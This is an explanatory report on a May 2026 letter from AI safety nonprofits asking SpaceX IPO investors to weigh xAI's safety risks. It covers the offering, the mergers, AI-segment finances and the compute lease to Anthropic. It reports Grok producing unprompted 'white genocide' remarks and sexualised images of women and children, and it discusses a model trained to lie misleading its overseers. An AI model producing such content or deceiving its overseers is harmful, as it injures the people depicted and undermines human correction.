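# The May 2026 letter asking SpaceX investors to weigh xAI's safety risks

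## SpaceX's share offering and how xAI became part of it

On 19 May 2026, four nonprofits that work on AI safety published an open letter to prospective investors in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. SpaceX had bought xAI, Musk's artificial intelligence company, in February and was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. The signatories argued that xAI's poor safety record carried financial risks that the share price might not reflect, and they asked SpaceX to disclose more. On 20 May, SpaceX published its prospectus, the document describing the offering to buyers. It offered 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, a total of $75 billion, and trading began on 12 June. Fortune (2026) had expected the listing to be the biggest ever.

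WIRED reported that the coalition behind the letter consisted of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, Encode AI, The Midas Project, and Guidelight AI Standards, which two former OpenAI employees founded.

### What a company must publish before it sells shares

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. It raises money for the company and lets anyone with a brokerage account become a part owner. Until June 2026 SpaceX was a private company. Employees, funds and other selected investors could hold its shares, but the shares did not trade on a stock exchange.

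In the United States the company must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. Most of the statement is the prospectus, which covers the business, the accounts, the owners and the terms of the sale. The company cannot complete a sale until the SEC declares the statement effective. Declaring it effective is not an endorsement, and the cover of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor judged whether the document is accurate or adequate.

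A risk factor is a passage in which a company warns of something that could harm its business or share price. As Satter, Wang and Dastin (2026) explained for Reuters, the law requires these warnings in order to alert investors. The warnings also help protect the company against later lawsuits, because a shareholder who could have read about a danger will find it harder to claim that the company hid it. Companies therefore have a reason to warn of many risks. SpaceX's summary of its main risk factors has 25 entries, including delays to its Starship rocket, debris in orbit, the regulation of its AI products and Musk's control of the board.

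A company can list a risk factor without expecting the harm to occur, and the risk factors section is not a record of past problems. SpaceX introduced its risk factors by cautioning that it mentioned past events "by way of example only", and that readers should not infer from them whether a given problem had already occurred.

SpaceX first submitted its registration statement to the SEC confidentially. Since 2012, companies have been able to submit drafts this way and publish only a later version. National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO About to Launch Into Orbit* (2026) explains that a company that had to publish at once might reveal sensitive information and then postpone or abandon the sale. SEC staff send comments on the draft, and the company revises it. The comments stay private until after the listing. The public version must appear at least 15 days before the roadshow, the presentations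 where the company and its banks seek orders from investors, according to Defense Daily's *Bloomberg, CNBC Report SpaceX Submitted Confidential Filing For IPO*.

### How xAI came to belong to SpaceX

xAI dates from 2023. It develops Grok, a chatbot and the family of large language models behind it, which SpaceX describes in the prospectus as frontier models. In ordinary use a frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at the time, so a developer can drop out of the group simply by standing still. SpaceX's glossary has a looser definition, a "leading-edge, sophisticated large language model, such as Grok", which makes Grok a frontier model by example. Whether xAI would go on building such models was one of the things the coalition wanted SpaceX to tell investors.

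xAI became part of SpaceX through two purchases, both between companies that Musk controlled. In the first, effective 28 March 2025, xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Fortune (2026) put the price at $33 billion, all in shares, and quoted Musk's explanation at the time that the two companies' futures were "intertwined". Grok draws on posts on X and has an existing audience in X's users.

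In the second, effective 2 February 2026, SpaceX bought xAI. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited sources who said the terms valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, which made xAI a fifth of the combined company. xAI's investors were to receive 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, according to a source in a Reuters report that Dawn published as *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*. The deal was the largest merger on record, ahead of Vodafone's $203 billion purchase of Mannesmann in 2000, according to figures in The News.

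WIRED's report on the coalition's letter mistakenly dates this second purchase to "last year". Only the purchase of X happened in 2025. SpaceX dates the xAI purchase to 2 February 2026 in its first confidential draft and later filings, and the press reported the deal at the time.

Musk controlled both companies, so the $250 billion price for xAI was not negotiated between independent parties, but it was in line with earlier valuations. The News reported that xAI had last been valued at $230 billion, in November, and SpaceX at $800 billion in a recent sale of shares by insiders. The merger terms valued SpaceX 25% higher and xAI about 9% higher than those figures.

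Because the companies were under common control, SpaceX recast its past results to include xAI and X, so its 2025 figures cover businesses it did not own until 2026. It reports Grok, X and its AI data centres together as its "AI segment", which had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025. By June 2026 the unit had been renamed SpaceXAI (Fortune, 2026). Investors could not buy into SpaceX's rockets or Starlink, the satellite internet service that earns most of its revenue, without also buying into Grok and X.

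### The size and price of the offering

SpaceX offered 555,555,555 new shares at $135 each, for a total of $75 billion, and expected to keep about $74.4 billion after fees and expenses. It listed the expansion of its AI computing infrastructure first among its uses for the money, ahead of rockets and satellites, so buyers were funding xAI's growth as well as taking on the existing business.

SpaceX was selling a little over 4% of itself, based on the roughly 13.1 billion shares it expected to have outstanding after the offering, and Musk would keep 82.4% of the votes. At $135 a share, the whole company was valued at about $1.77 trillion. That total includes some 1.3 billion restricted shares that Musk can vote but will own outright only if SpaceX meets certain targets, including a colony of a million people on Mars. Without those shares, the figure is nearer $1.59 trillion.

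Buyers in June also paid about 28% more per share than the merger price, adjusted for a stock split. The News reported in February that the combined company expected to price its shares at about $527, which is roughly $105 after SpaceX split each share into five in May.

SpaceX set its offer price in an unusual way. Companies generally print a price range in the prospectus, take orders during the roadshow and then settle on a figure. Early versions of SpaceX's prospectus had blanks for such a range, but on 3 June the company filled in a single expected price of $135. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gave the same price on 11 June. Investors persuaded by the coalition could order fewer shares or none, but the offer price stayed the same whatever they did.

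The familiar figure of $75 billion leaves out the shares sold under an option. SpaceX had given the underwriters, the banks that handled the sale, the option to buy another 83,333,333 shares at the same price, and they bought all of them. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) puts the total at 638,888,888 shares and the gross proceeds at about $85.7 billion. The gross figure looks slightly wrong, because that many shares at $135 each come to $86.25 billion, and SpaceX had listed $85.7 billion in the prospectus as its proceeds after costs.

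### Where the letter fell in the sequence

The offering took 74 days from the first draft to the first day of trading.

- 30 March 2026: SpaceX sent the SEC the draft now public as SpaceX's *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It left the size and price blank but already described both mergers. News of the filing broke on 1 April, which is why some accounts give that date.
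- 21 April: Reuters, which had seen the unpublished prospectus, reported some of its risk factors. Wang (2026), in *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*, covered the warnings about data centres in orbit and settlements on the Moon and Mars.
- 23 April: A second Reuters report, by Satter and colleagues, covered the warnings about xAI. SpaceX had written that investigations into sexualised images made with Grok could cost it access to some markets.
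- 24 April: The SEC's staff sent their first comments, 56 of them. The average in a recent sample of 50 offerings was 22, according to Usvyatsky and McKenna (2026), in *Post-mortem*, though other large and complicated companies have received as many or more.
- 7 May: SpaceX submitted a revised draft, again in confidence.
- 19 May: The coalition published its letter.
- 20 May: SpaceX filed the registration statement publicly.
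- 1 June: SpaceX filed SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), still without a price.
- 3 June: SpaceX filed the second amendment, with the number of shares and the price.
- 4 June: The roadshow began, 15 days after the public filing and so on the earliest date that the rule allowed.
- 9 June: Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate's banking committee, wrote to the SEC. She wanted a delay, and the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Calls on SEC to Delay SpaceX IPO* (2026) lists her main grounds as the valuation, the governance of the company and the exposure of people who save through index funds.
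- 11 June: The SEC declared the registration statement effective.
- 12 June: Trading began on the Nasdaq exchange.
- 15 June: The sale closed, with the underwriters' extra shares included.

The coalition's letter of 19 May came too late to shape SpaceX's first public filing, which SpaceX published the next day. SpaceX had already written two drafts and had had the SEC's first comments for more than three weeks. It amended the filing 13 and 15 days after the letter, and could have used either amendment to respond before the sale. Investors had 23 days to consider the letter before the registration statement took effect, and could read it alongside the prospectus on all but the first of those days.

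Dates alone cannot show that the coalition caused any change in the amendments. The SEC's staff sent four rounds of comments. Usvyatsky and McKenna compared the first draft with the public filing and found that revisions to the risk factors matched the staff's requests. A sentence added in June could have come from the regulator, SpaceX's lawyers or another critic.

The coalition wrote its letter before SpaceX had published a prospectus, so its requests concerned what the prospectus should contain, and the letter cannot show whether SpaceX met them. At least one of the dangers it raised with investors had already been public for almost four weeks, in SpaceX's own words. Reuters reported on 23 April that SpaceX was warning of investigations into Grok and had written that loss of access to certain markets "has occurred in the past".

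## The coalition's case: a poor safety record is a financial risk

The coalition was writing to people deciding whether to buy SpaceX shares, so it made a financial argument. Its members work on AI safety because they worry about harm to the public, but a prospective shareholder can follow the argument without sharing that worry. The coalition claimed that neglecting safety eventually costs a company money, and that SpaceX's new shareholders would bear some of that cost.

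### The people and groups behind the letter

Two former OpenAI employees founded Guidelight AI Standards, which co-wrote the letter. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, resigned from OpenAI in 2024, and Page Hedley, a policy adviser, left in 2019. Private donors fund the group, according to WIRED, which did not name them. Guidelight wants to write uniform benchmarks that AI companies can reasonably follow, and to publish assessments of the companies' safety practices that policymakers, investors and journalists can understand. The letter about xAI was its first public step toward these goals.

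Both founders traced the idea to their time at OpenAI. Hedley told WIRED he had learned there that people inside the company were worried too and "don't have all the answers". Adler described commercial pressure to deal with safety problems quickly. He thought this was often appropriate, but said that companies cannot handle some problems on a "just-in-time basis". This matters to the financial argument because, if some safety work takes years, a company that has put it off cannot get it done quickly by spending more when a regulator demands it.

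Of the other three signatories, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology uses litigation and legal advocacy to reduce risks from new technologies. Encode AI, which began as a student movement, campaigns for AI legislation. The Midas Project monitors whether AI companies keep their published safety commitments.

None of the coalition's four members is an investment firm, and Guidelight's founders used to work for one of xAI's main competitors. A sceptical investor could reasonably discount its judgements for both reasons. But much of its evidence was easier to check, because it came from press reports and the public actions of state officials.

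### The argument in five steps

In its strongest form, the coalition's argument runs as follows:

1. xAI invests less in safety than other developers of frontier models.
2. As a result, its products cause more incidents.
3. Incidents lead to investigations, lawsuits, new regulation and lost markets.
4. Since SpaceX bought xAI in February, those costs fall on SpaceX's shareholders.
5. Investors lack the facts they would need to estimate the costs, so the share price may not reflect them.

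The coalition's case rests partly on facts. SpaceX owns xAI, several serious incidents happened, and officials responded to them. The coalition infers that weak safety work caused the incidents. It predicts that more will follow and that they will cost enough to matter to a company valued at well over a trillion dollars.

The prediction depends on the inference about causes. Past incidents are a reasonable guide to future ones if xAI still neglects safety, but are of little use for prediction if they resulted from accidents that xAI has since fixed. An investor can count what Grok's misbehaviour has already cost without knowing why it happened.

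### Whether weak safety work caused the incidents

As evidence that xAI invested little in safety, the coalition cited a Washington Post report that the company had "two or three" people working on it as of January. The coalition also argued that xAI had fallen behind the industry in publishing detailed safety frameworks, which explain what severe risks a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Among the incidents the coalition raised, WIRED highlighted Grok's unprompted remarks about "white genocide" and the thousands of sexualised images of women and children that Grok generated and that spread widely on X.

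The two sets of evidence concern different risks. The framework WIRED mentions would cover the use of AI models in cyberattacks, while the incidents involved offensive and abusive content. A better plan for cyberattacks would not have stopped the images. Both problems could still have a common cause if managers give all safety work too few people and too little time. The staffing figure supports that explanation, though it is one newspaper's count at one date.

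Another possible cause is that xAI meant Grok to be less restrained than other chatbots. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that SpaceX warned investors about Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which produce raunchy images or voice responses with fewer safety filters. To the extent that incidents come from features like these, hiring more safety staff would not be enough. xAI would have to restrict or withdraw features it sells, and the cost would be lost revenue rather than a larger payroll.

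Hedley went further in his WIRED interview than the coalition did in the passages of the letter that the press quoted. He said xAI's safety practices were the worst "nearly across the board" among frontier developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He also said the number of incidents at xAI, and the attention they drew from regulators, were "far out of proportion to its market share".

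Comparing incidents with market share is sensible, since a chatbot with more users has more chances to go wrong. But some of the difference Hedley described may arise because Grok's failures are easier to see. Grok answers many of its users publicly on X, where anyone can see and share a bad reply, while most conversations with other chatbots are private. That would weaken his claim about safety practices more than it would weaken the financial argument, because regulators and plaintiffs act on the failures they can see.

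The Future of Life Institute's later *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, partly supports him. It moved xAI from fourth place to seventh and gave it a failing grade, but ranked the French company Mistral last.

### How incidents become costs for SpaceX shareholders

After the sexualised images spread, at least 37 US attorneys general wrote to xAI demanding that it protect women and children on its platform. The letter matters to investors because attorneys general can also investigate and sue the company.

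SpaceX's accounts already included some of the cost by the time of the offering. According to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, the company had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses as of December 2025, partly because of complaints about sexualised images from Grok. The figure covers xAI because SpaceX recast its accounts to include it. Under US accounting rules, a company records such a provision when it considers a loss probable and can reasonably estimate the amount, so SpaceX no longer considered losses remote on at least some claims.

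New cases also kept arriving. The day before SpaceX's shares began trading, Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported a lawsuit by a former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank. One employment claim is small next to a $75 billion offering, but it may matter more for the internal safety documents that could come out in court if the case proceeds.

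Hedley argued that SpaceX could face a greater risk of regulation and litigation than other AI developers. WIRED noted that lawmakers were increasingly alarmed by the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and that the Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order to give intelligence agencies more oversight of AI models.

That prospect seemed to recede within days. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) wrote in his 24 May newsletter that the administration had suddenly postponed its order on AI regulation, apparently after technology executives called. By August the government was involved again. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, described a meeting between the government and the major AI companies that was meant to end confusion in the industry.

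Hedley's expectation of more government involvement therefore looks more plausible than it did in late May. The outcome also shows that if the government keeps its rules private, outside investors cannot work out what compliance will cost, however much SpaceX discloses about xAI.

General rules would also apply to xAI's competitors. Such rules would put xAI at a particular disadvantage only if it had more work to do than they did to comply. The coalition's claim about low investment implies that it would, so this part of the forecast is only as strong as the evidence on xAI's safety practices.

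After the merger, any such losses fell on everyone who owned SpaceX, not just on xAI's own backers. In February, Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI's parent company as carrying billions of dollars in debt and facing growing regulatory scrutiny over the images.

A parent company is not normally liable for a subsidiary's debts, so a ruinous judgment against xAI alone might reach only xAI's assets. SpaceX's shareholders would still lose the value of those assets, and the merger terms valued xAI at a fifth of the combined company. Even without legal liability, a dispute between the government and one part of the company could make the government a more difficult customer for the rest, and SpaceX earns a good deal of money from government contracts.

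### Why the coalition called the risks "unpriced"

A share price can fully reflect a serious risk. Buyers who know about the risk offer less, and the lower price compensates them for taking it on. The coalition therefore needed more than a bad safety record to show that xAI's risks were unpriced.

Much of that record was already familiar. The press had covered the images and the official reaction to them for months, and Reuters had reported SpaceX's own draft warnings in April. Large investors had very likely heard of Grok's problems by 19 May.

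The coalition argued that investors knew about the problems but could not estimate their financial impact. It wrote that investors needed more information to price SpaceX's AI business reasonably, "accounting for both the upside and the downside", as quoted in Benzinga's *AI Safety Coalition Urges SpaceX Investors To Weigh xAI Risks Ahead Of IPO*.

Suppose an investor fears a $1 billion penalty. If the chance of it is 5% a year, the expected cost is $50 million a year; if the chance is 50%, the expected cost is $500 million. Two investors who have read the same news stories could arrive at these different estimates. The actual chance depends on how often serious failures occur inside xAI, including those that never become public, and whether they are becoming rarer. xAI is in a much better position to know that than any buyer of the shares.

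The argument supports the coalition's request for information better than it supports a claim that SpaceX was overvalued. Investors who lack facts can overestimate a danger as easily as underestimate it, and a cautious buyer may treat a company's silence as bad news and pay less for its shares.

The word "unpriced" also fits the timing poorly, because SpaceX had not yet announced an offer price on 19 May. Investors had only the valuation from the merger and press reports that SpaceX hoped to raise up to $75 billion. The coalition was predicting that the offer price would not reflect the risks.

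### The cost of catching up

Adler also told WIRED that controlling the risks of AI "takes serious investment" and that xAI appeared to have under-invested in the past. By his reasoning, investors should ask how much it would cost xAI, and therefore its shareholders, to manage the risks responsibly if it stayed at the frontier. They should also ask what might happen if xAI did not, since shareholders could later have to pay for accidents.

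Adler gave no figure, and the size of the first bill depends on what it includes. Salaries are probably the smaller part. On a generous assumption, a hundred specialists at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, less than 2% of the AI segment's $6.4 billion operating loss in 2025. The larger costs would come from holding back a model until testing is finished, using scarce computing capacity for the tests, and giving up features that attract users but also cause incidents. Those costs will hurt a company that is trying to catch up more than one that is already ahead.

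Adler's question applies only if xAI stays at the frontier, and by May outsiders were no longer sure that it would.

### The computing lease to Anthropic

Shortly before the letter appeared, SpaceX agreed to rent a large part of its AI computing capacity to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete directly with Grok. In his newsletter of 10 May, Evans (2026) wrote that Anthropic had leased Colossus, the 300-megawatt data centre that xAI had built very quickly. He thought it obvious why Anthropic wanted the capacity, since demand for its products had grown far faster than it had planned for. SpaceX's decision was more puzzling, because frontier developers need enormous amounts of computing to train new models and do not usually rent it to a rival.

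The coalition raised the same question in its letter, which WIRED quoted. It wrote that outsiders could not tell after the deal whether xAI, now part of a bigger group, was "still a frontier-AI competitor".

Others were asking this too. Five days before the letter, *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) suggested that Grok had fallen behind other frontier models and that xAI's spare computing capacity now looked too valuable to waste on it. But The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to May 17, 2026* (2026) relayed Musk's report that xAI had finished the first and main stage of training for a model three times the size of Grok 4.3, which was due for release in three to four weeks. A company that has given up on frontier models does not normally train one that large, though Musk promised only the next model and left the longer-term plan open.

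The prospectus made the price of the lease public the day after the coalition wrote. SpaceX would receive $1.25 billion a month. That is $3.75 billion a quarter, more than four times the $818 million in revenue that Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reported for the whole AI unit in the first quarter of 2026. In June, Google agreed to rent further capacity for $920 million a month. Evans (2026) concluded that SpaceX now seemed to be renting out well over half of xAI's computing, and asked whether SpaceX's investors were buying a company that develops models or one that rents out computing.

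Whether xAI mainly rents out computing capacity or keeps developing frontier models affects the safety argument as much as the revenue forecast. If it mainly rents out capacity, its customers develop the models, and regulators or plaintiffs who object to what those models do would pursue the customers first. SpaceX would avoid much of the expense Adler had in mind, but it would also give up the prospect of Grok competing with the best models. If xAI keeps developing frontier models, shareholders keep that prospect and take on the risks of developing them.

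Even if xAI stopped developing frontier models, some risks would remain. A less capable Grok could still generate illegal images, and users could still spread them on X.

### What the coalition asked for and what it conceded

Press accounts of the letter describe four requests:

- SpaceX should tell investors whether xAI intends to continue developing frontier models.
- If xAI does continue, it should publish a safety and governance plan.
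- SpaceX should disclose the full record of safety incidents at xAI.
- SpaceX should provide projections of capability, meaning what it expects xAI's models to be able to do.

The first two requests come from WIRED's report, and the others from other press summaries of the letter. A full record of incidents would help investors judge how often things go wrong. Projections of capability would help them judge how bad a future failure could be, because a model that can find security flaws by itself can do more damage than one that writes offensive posts. The plan would give them some idea of what xAI was prepared to spend and when it would hold a model back.

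The coalition had no power to make xAI publish the plan, although WIRED writes that the company "should be required" to do so. The coalition also did not represent shareholders who could threaten to withhold their money. Investors could make the plan a condition of buying, and regulators could ask for some of the information. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reported on 16 June that, after the listing, SOC Investment Group had complained to the SEC about missing information on xAI, including the departure of several of its co-founders.

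Unlike Senator Warren three weeks later, the coalition did not ask SpaceX or the SEC to delay the offering. It acknowledged that xAI had made some recent improvements, including expanding an existing agreement with the White House that allows tests of xAI's models before their public release. The coalition called xAI's record "serious enough to warrant scrutiny" but added that "it has not, by itself, foreclosed a better future for the company".

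This concession makes the coalition's position easier to defend but weakens the forecast of future losses. If xAI is improving, a forecast based on its past incidents will be too high. An investor would then want to know how fast xAI is improving, which the plan and the incident record could help show.

Neither SpaceX nor xAI immediately responded to WIRED's questions about the letter, and SpaceX had not replied to Benzinga by publication time. The prospectus, which gave the company's view of its AI business, came out a day later.

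## SpaceX's case for its AI business

SpaceX did not immediately reply to the letter, so this account of its position relies on the prospectus and on what Elon Musk and his colleagues have told investors since. Nearly all of their case is commercial. SpaceX argues that AI is its largest opportunity, that its rockets and satellites give it an advantage in AI, and that it can earn money from computing capacity even if Grok never catches up with its rivals. Musk also makes a safety argument, which predates the merger and concerns the kind of AI that xAI is trying to build.

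### The size of the market

SpaceX claimed in its prospectus to have "the largest actionable total addressable market in human history", as quoted in lagoswriter's *As Grok flounders, SpaceX bets future on beating Big Tech at AI* (2026). A total addressable market is an estimate of what all possible customers could spend on the kinds of product a company sells. SpaceX estimated its market at $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion for AI. For comparison, the US economy produces about $32 trillion a year.

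An estimate that large makes sense only if AI takes over much of the world's paid work. Musk expects something close to that. In August he told analysts that AI might be able to do every digital task by the end of 2027. If he is right, SpaceX could do very well with a small share. One percent of $26.5 trillion is $265 billion, about 14 times its total revenue in 2025.

But investors can't tell from the size of a market who will win it. SpaceX's AI revenue in 2025 was about 0.01% of the $26.5 trillion, and much of that revenue came from X. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) reports that 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features in March, out of 550 million users of Grok and X combined. SpaceX cautioned readers of the prospectus "not to place undue reliance" on its estimates of market size.

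### What the AI segment earned and spent

In 2025 the AI segment had revenue of about $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.355 billion, so it spent roughly three dollars for every dollar it took in. Revenue from X and Grok subscriptions grew by $365 million that year, advertising revenue by $116 million and data licensing revenue by $88 million.

The loss excludes most of what SpaceX paid for data centres that year. Companies record equipment purchases as capital spending and deduct the cost from profit over the years they use the equipment. AI capital spending in 2025 was $12.727 billion, out of a company total of $20.737 billion. Some press reports confused the two figures. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* gives the numbers for the first quarter of 2026, and SpaceX (2026) gave the second-quarter numbers on its 4 August earnings call.

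| Period | AI revenue | AI operating loss | AI capital spending | Whole company's capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | $6.4 billion | $12.7 billion | $20.7 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $0.8 billion | $2.5 billion | $7.7 billion | $10.1 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $2.6 billion | $1.3 billion | $15.8 billion | $18.4 billion |

AI's share of SpaceX's capital spending rose from 61% in 2025 to 86% in the second quarter of 2026. Starlink could not have paid for the AI spending by itself. According to the investor Tunguz, it earned $4.4 billion in operating income in 2025, about a third of what SpaceX spent on AI equipment.

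### How rockets and satellites are supposed to help

SpaceX argued in its public filing of 20 May, *Space Exploration Technologies* (2026), that its reusable rockets and satellite factories would let it deploy AI computing in orbit cheaply and quickly. The satellites would run on sunlight and shed heat into space, avoiding the electricity shortage that holds back data centres on the ground. Starlink would supply the connections. Grok would use some of the computing, and X would provide Grok with data and an audience.

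No competitor has all of these parts, and a company that launches its own satellites at cost could be very hard to undercut. But orbital computing is still a plan, and SpaceX warned in its April draft that the idea might not be commercially viable. The prospectus gave 2028 as the earliest date for the first satellites, which Musk moved up to 2027 in August.

Musk also argued that rocket engineers can build ordinary data centres better than anyone else, comparing them to the New York Yankees playing a Little League team. SpaceX's computing capacity grew from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in the year to June 2026. The speed of construction is weak evidence that the merger helped, though, because xAI had built its first Colossus data centre unusually fast before SpaceX owned it.

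The software is better evidence for SpaceX's case. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that, according to Musk, his team spent six to eight months rewriting the programs that train and run its models. Engineers who had worked on Starlink and Starship took part. SpaceX also plans to train Grok 5 on all the data it has produced in about 25 years, which Musk says will make Grok "by far the best engineer". Rivals cannot easily copy that data, but nobody outside the company can judge its value until Grok 5 is released.

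So far SpaceX has helped xAI most clearly with money. In the second quarter SpaceX raised $85.7 billion from the share offering and borrowed $25 billion through bonds at an average interest rate of 5.855%. As a separate company with losses twice its revenue, xAI would very probably have paid more to borrow.

### Renting computing to competitors

The lease to Anthropic gives SpaceX a way to profit from AI without having the best model. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, Anthropic is paying $15 billion a year through May 2029. That is nearly as much as SpaceX earned in 2025 from rockets and Starlink together. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, said in August that new computing equipment was paying for itself in less than a year.

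Customers may not stay that long. The Primer Desk (2026) points out that either party can end the cloud contracts on 90 days' notice, but SpaceX cannot cancel its own spending commitments. If a customer left after six months, SpaceX might have recovered only half the cost of the equipment and would need another customer. While computing power is scarce, it could find one quickly, perhaps at a higher price. Musk expects the shortage to last because he thinks demand is growing by 200% a year or more, while the output of memory chips, the current bottleneck, grows by about 20%. A glut would hurt SpaceX much more than losing one customer, since several could leave or demand lower prices at once.

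SpaceX also depends heavily on a few customers. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reports that a single buyer provided 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue in the second quarter, or about $1.5 billion. The buyer was apparently Anthropic, which competes directly with Grok.

The segment's improving results also look weaker once depreciation is counted. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the segment had adjusted EBITDA of $1.15 billion in the second quarter and $14.1 billion in contracted future sales. Adjusted EBITDA leaves out interest, tax and depreciation, among other costs. Depreciation, the gradual loss in value of equipment such as chips, is one of the main costs for a company that rents out chips. With depreciation included, the segment lost $1.26 billion.

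Morningstar takes the lease as evidence that Grok does not protect SpaceX from competition, because a company that relied on its model would be unlikely to rent the servers behind it to a rival. SpaceX could reply that it had more capacity than Grok needed and that idle chips earn nothing. Both can be true, and the lease makes SpaceX's AI business look stronger while making Grok look less important to it.

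### The purchase of Cursor

On 21 April, a month before the letter, SpaceX announced a deal with Cursor, which makes a popular AI tool for writing software. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) reports that SpaceX could either buy the company for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for joint work. SpaceX chose to buy, and by its August call it had met almost all the regulatory requirements.

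Cursor had more than a million daily users, many of them the kind of professional customers that Grok lacked. It could also help improve Grok, because a coding tool can record which suggestions programmers accept, change or reject, and an AI developer can train a model on those records. SpaceX added Cursor data to the training of Grok 4.5 before it owned Cursor.

The price was 30 times Cursor's annualized revenue of $2 billion. PitchBook doubted that the deal strengthened the case for xAI, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing new features at a record pace. Both companies sell their own coding tools, and Cursor has relied on their models for much of its service. SpaceX therefore needs Grok to become good enough at coding that Cursor's users would not miss OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

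### "Truth-seeking" as a safety argument

In the prospectus, SpaceX described Grok as part of a mission to develop "truth-seeking artificial intelligence". Musk had presented this aim as a form of safety before xAI released anything. In a Fox News interview in April 2023, he argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to destroy humanity, because people are an interesting part of it. He has also often cited HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills crew members after being ordered to hide the purpose of their mission from them. Musk concludes that developers should never train an AI to lie, even to avoid giving offence.

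The point about lying is the stronger of the two. People supervise an AI system partly by asking it what it has done and why. If training rewards a model for saying false things in some situations, it may learn to do so in others, including when its developers are checking its work. An honest model would be easier to correct whatever else was wrong with it, which is why many safety researchers who have little else in common with Musk also want honest models.

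However, accurate beliefs do not determine what a system will do with them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in his orthogonality thesis that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. A perfectly truthful model could give correct instructions for attacking a power grid. A model could also find people interesting without caring about them, just as scientists can find laboratory mice interesting and still harm them in experiments.

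It is also unclear whether xAI has achieved its aim, because Grok's unprompted remarks about "white genocide" are hard to reconcile with a reliable search for truth. Making Grok honest would not have prevented the sexualised images that have brought xAI much of its legal trouble. To prevent those, xAI had to restrict what Grok would produce.

### Grok's less restricted modes

SpaceX treats Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as product features, although it warned investors about them in its prospectus. There is a reasonable case for offering them, since other chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as help with a violent scene in a novel, and adults can decide whether they want a cruder or more permissive assistant. A developer with fewer users than its main rivals also needs a way to stand out.

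Letting users choose a mode works well for a voice mode that swears at a willing adult, but badly for an image generator that can undress a person in a photograph, because the person harmed did not choose the mode. Regulators and courts will not accept the user's consent in place of the victim's.

The commercial benefit is uncertain as well. Revenue from X and Grok subscriptions grew in 2025 by less than the $530 million that SpaceX had set aside for litigation, and only an unknown share of that growth can have come from people who wanted fewer restrictions. The comparison is rough, since that sum also covers other claims and subscribers may keep paying for years. But an investor could not assume that the permissive modes cover their costs.

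### Whether SpaceX still builds frontier models

The coalition asked in May whether xAI would remain a frontier developer, and SpaceX has kept releasing models since. Musk announced on 28 June that Grok 4.5 was in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reported that the model had 1.5 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Grok 4.5 came out in July, and Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, described it as the first model the company had trained with Cursor. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August and matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on an AI index, according to iClarified's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6, Matching GPT-5.6 Sol on AI Index* (2026).

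After that the company fell behind its own schedule. In June Musk had promised a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of the year. According to 新智元, several versions of Grok 4.8 were still in beta testing in early December. Grok 5 had not been released either. At the end of 2025 the plan was to release it in the first quarter of 2026, and in August Musk still expected it before the end of the year. When a user asked on 10 November whether Grok 4.8 could beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Musk said it could not, but he thought Grok 5 should be able to, perhaps in two or three months.

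SpaceX is therefore still trying to build frontier models, and for a time in August it was at least close to having one. By Musk's own account, it was behind again in November.

An analyst asked on the August call how SpaceX would divide its computing between Grok and paying customers. Musk expected the share for training Grok to fall over time to "maybe 10%", but SpaceX's total capacity is growing fast. Ten percent of the 2 gigawatts that SpaceX expected to have by the end of 2026 is 200 megawatts, two-thirds of the capacity of the original Colossus. In October SpaceX was confident of adding another 10 gigawatts in 2027, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), and a tenth of that would be 1 gigawatt.

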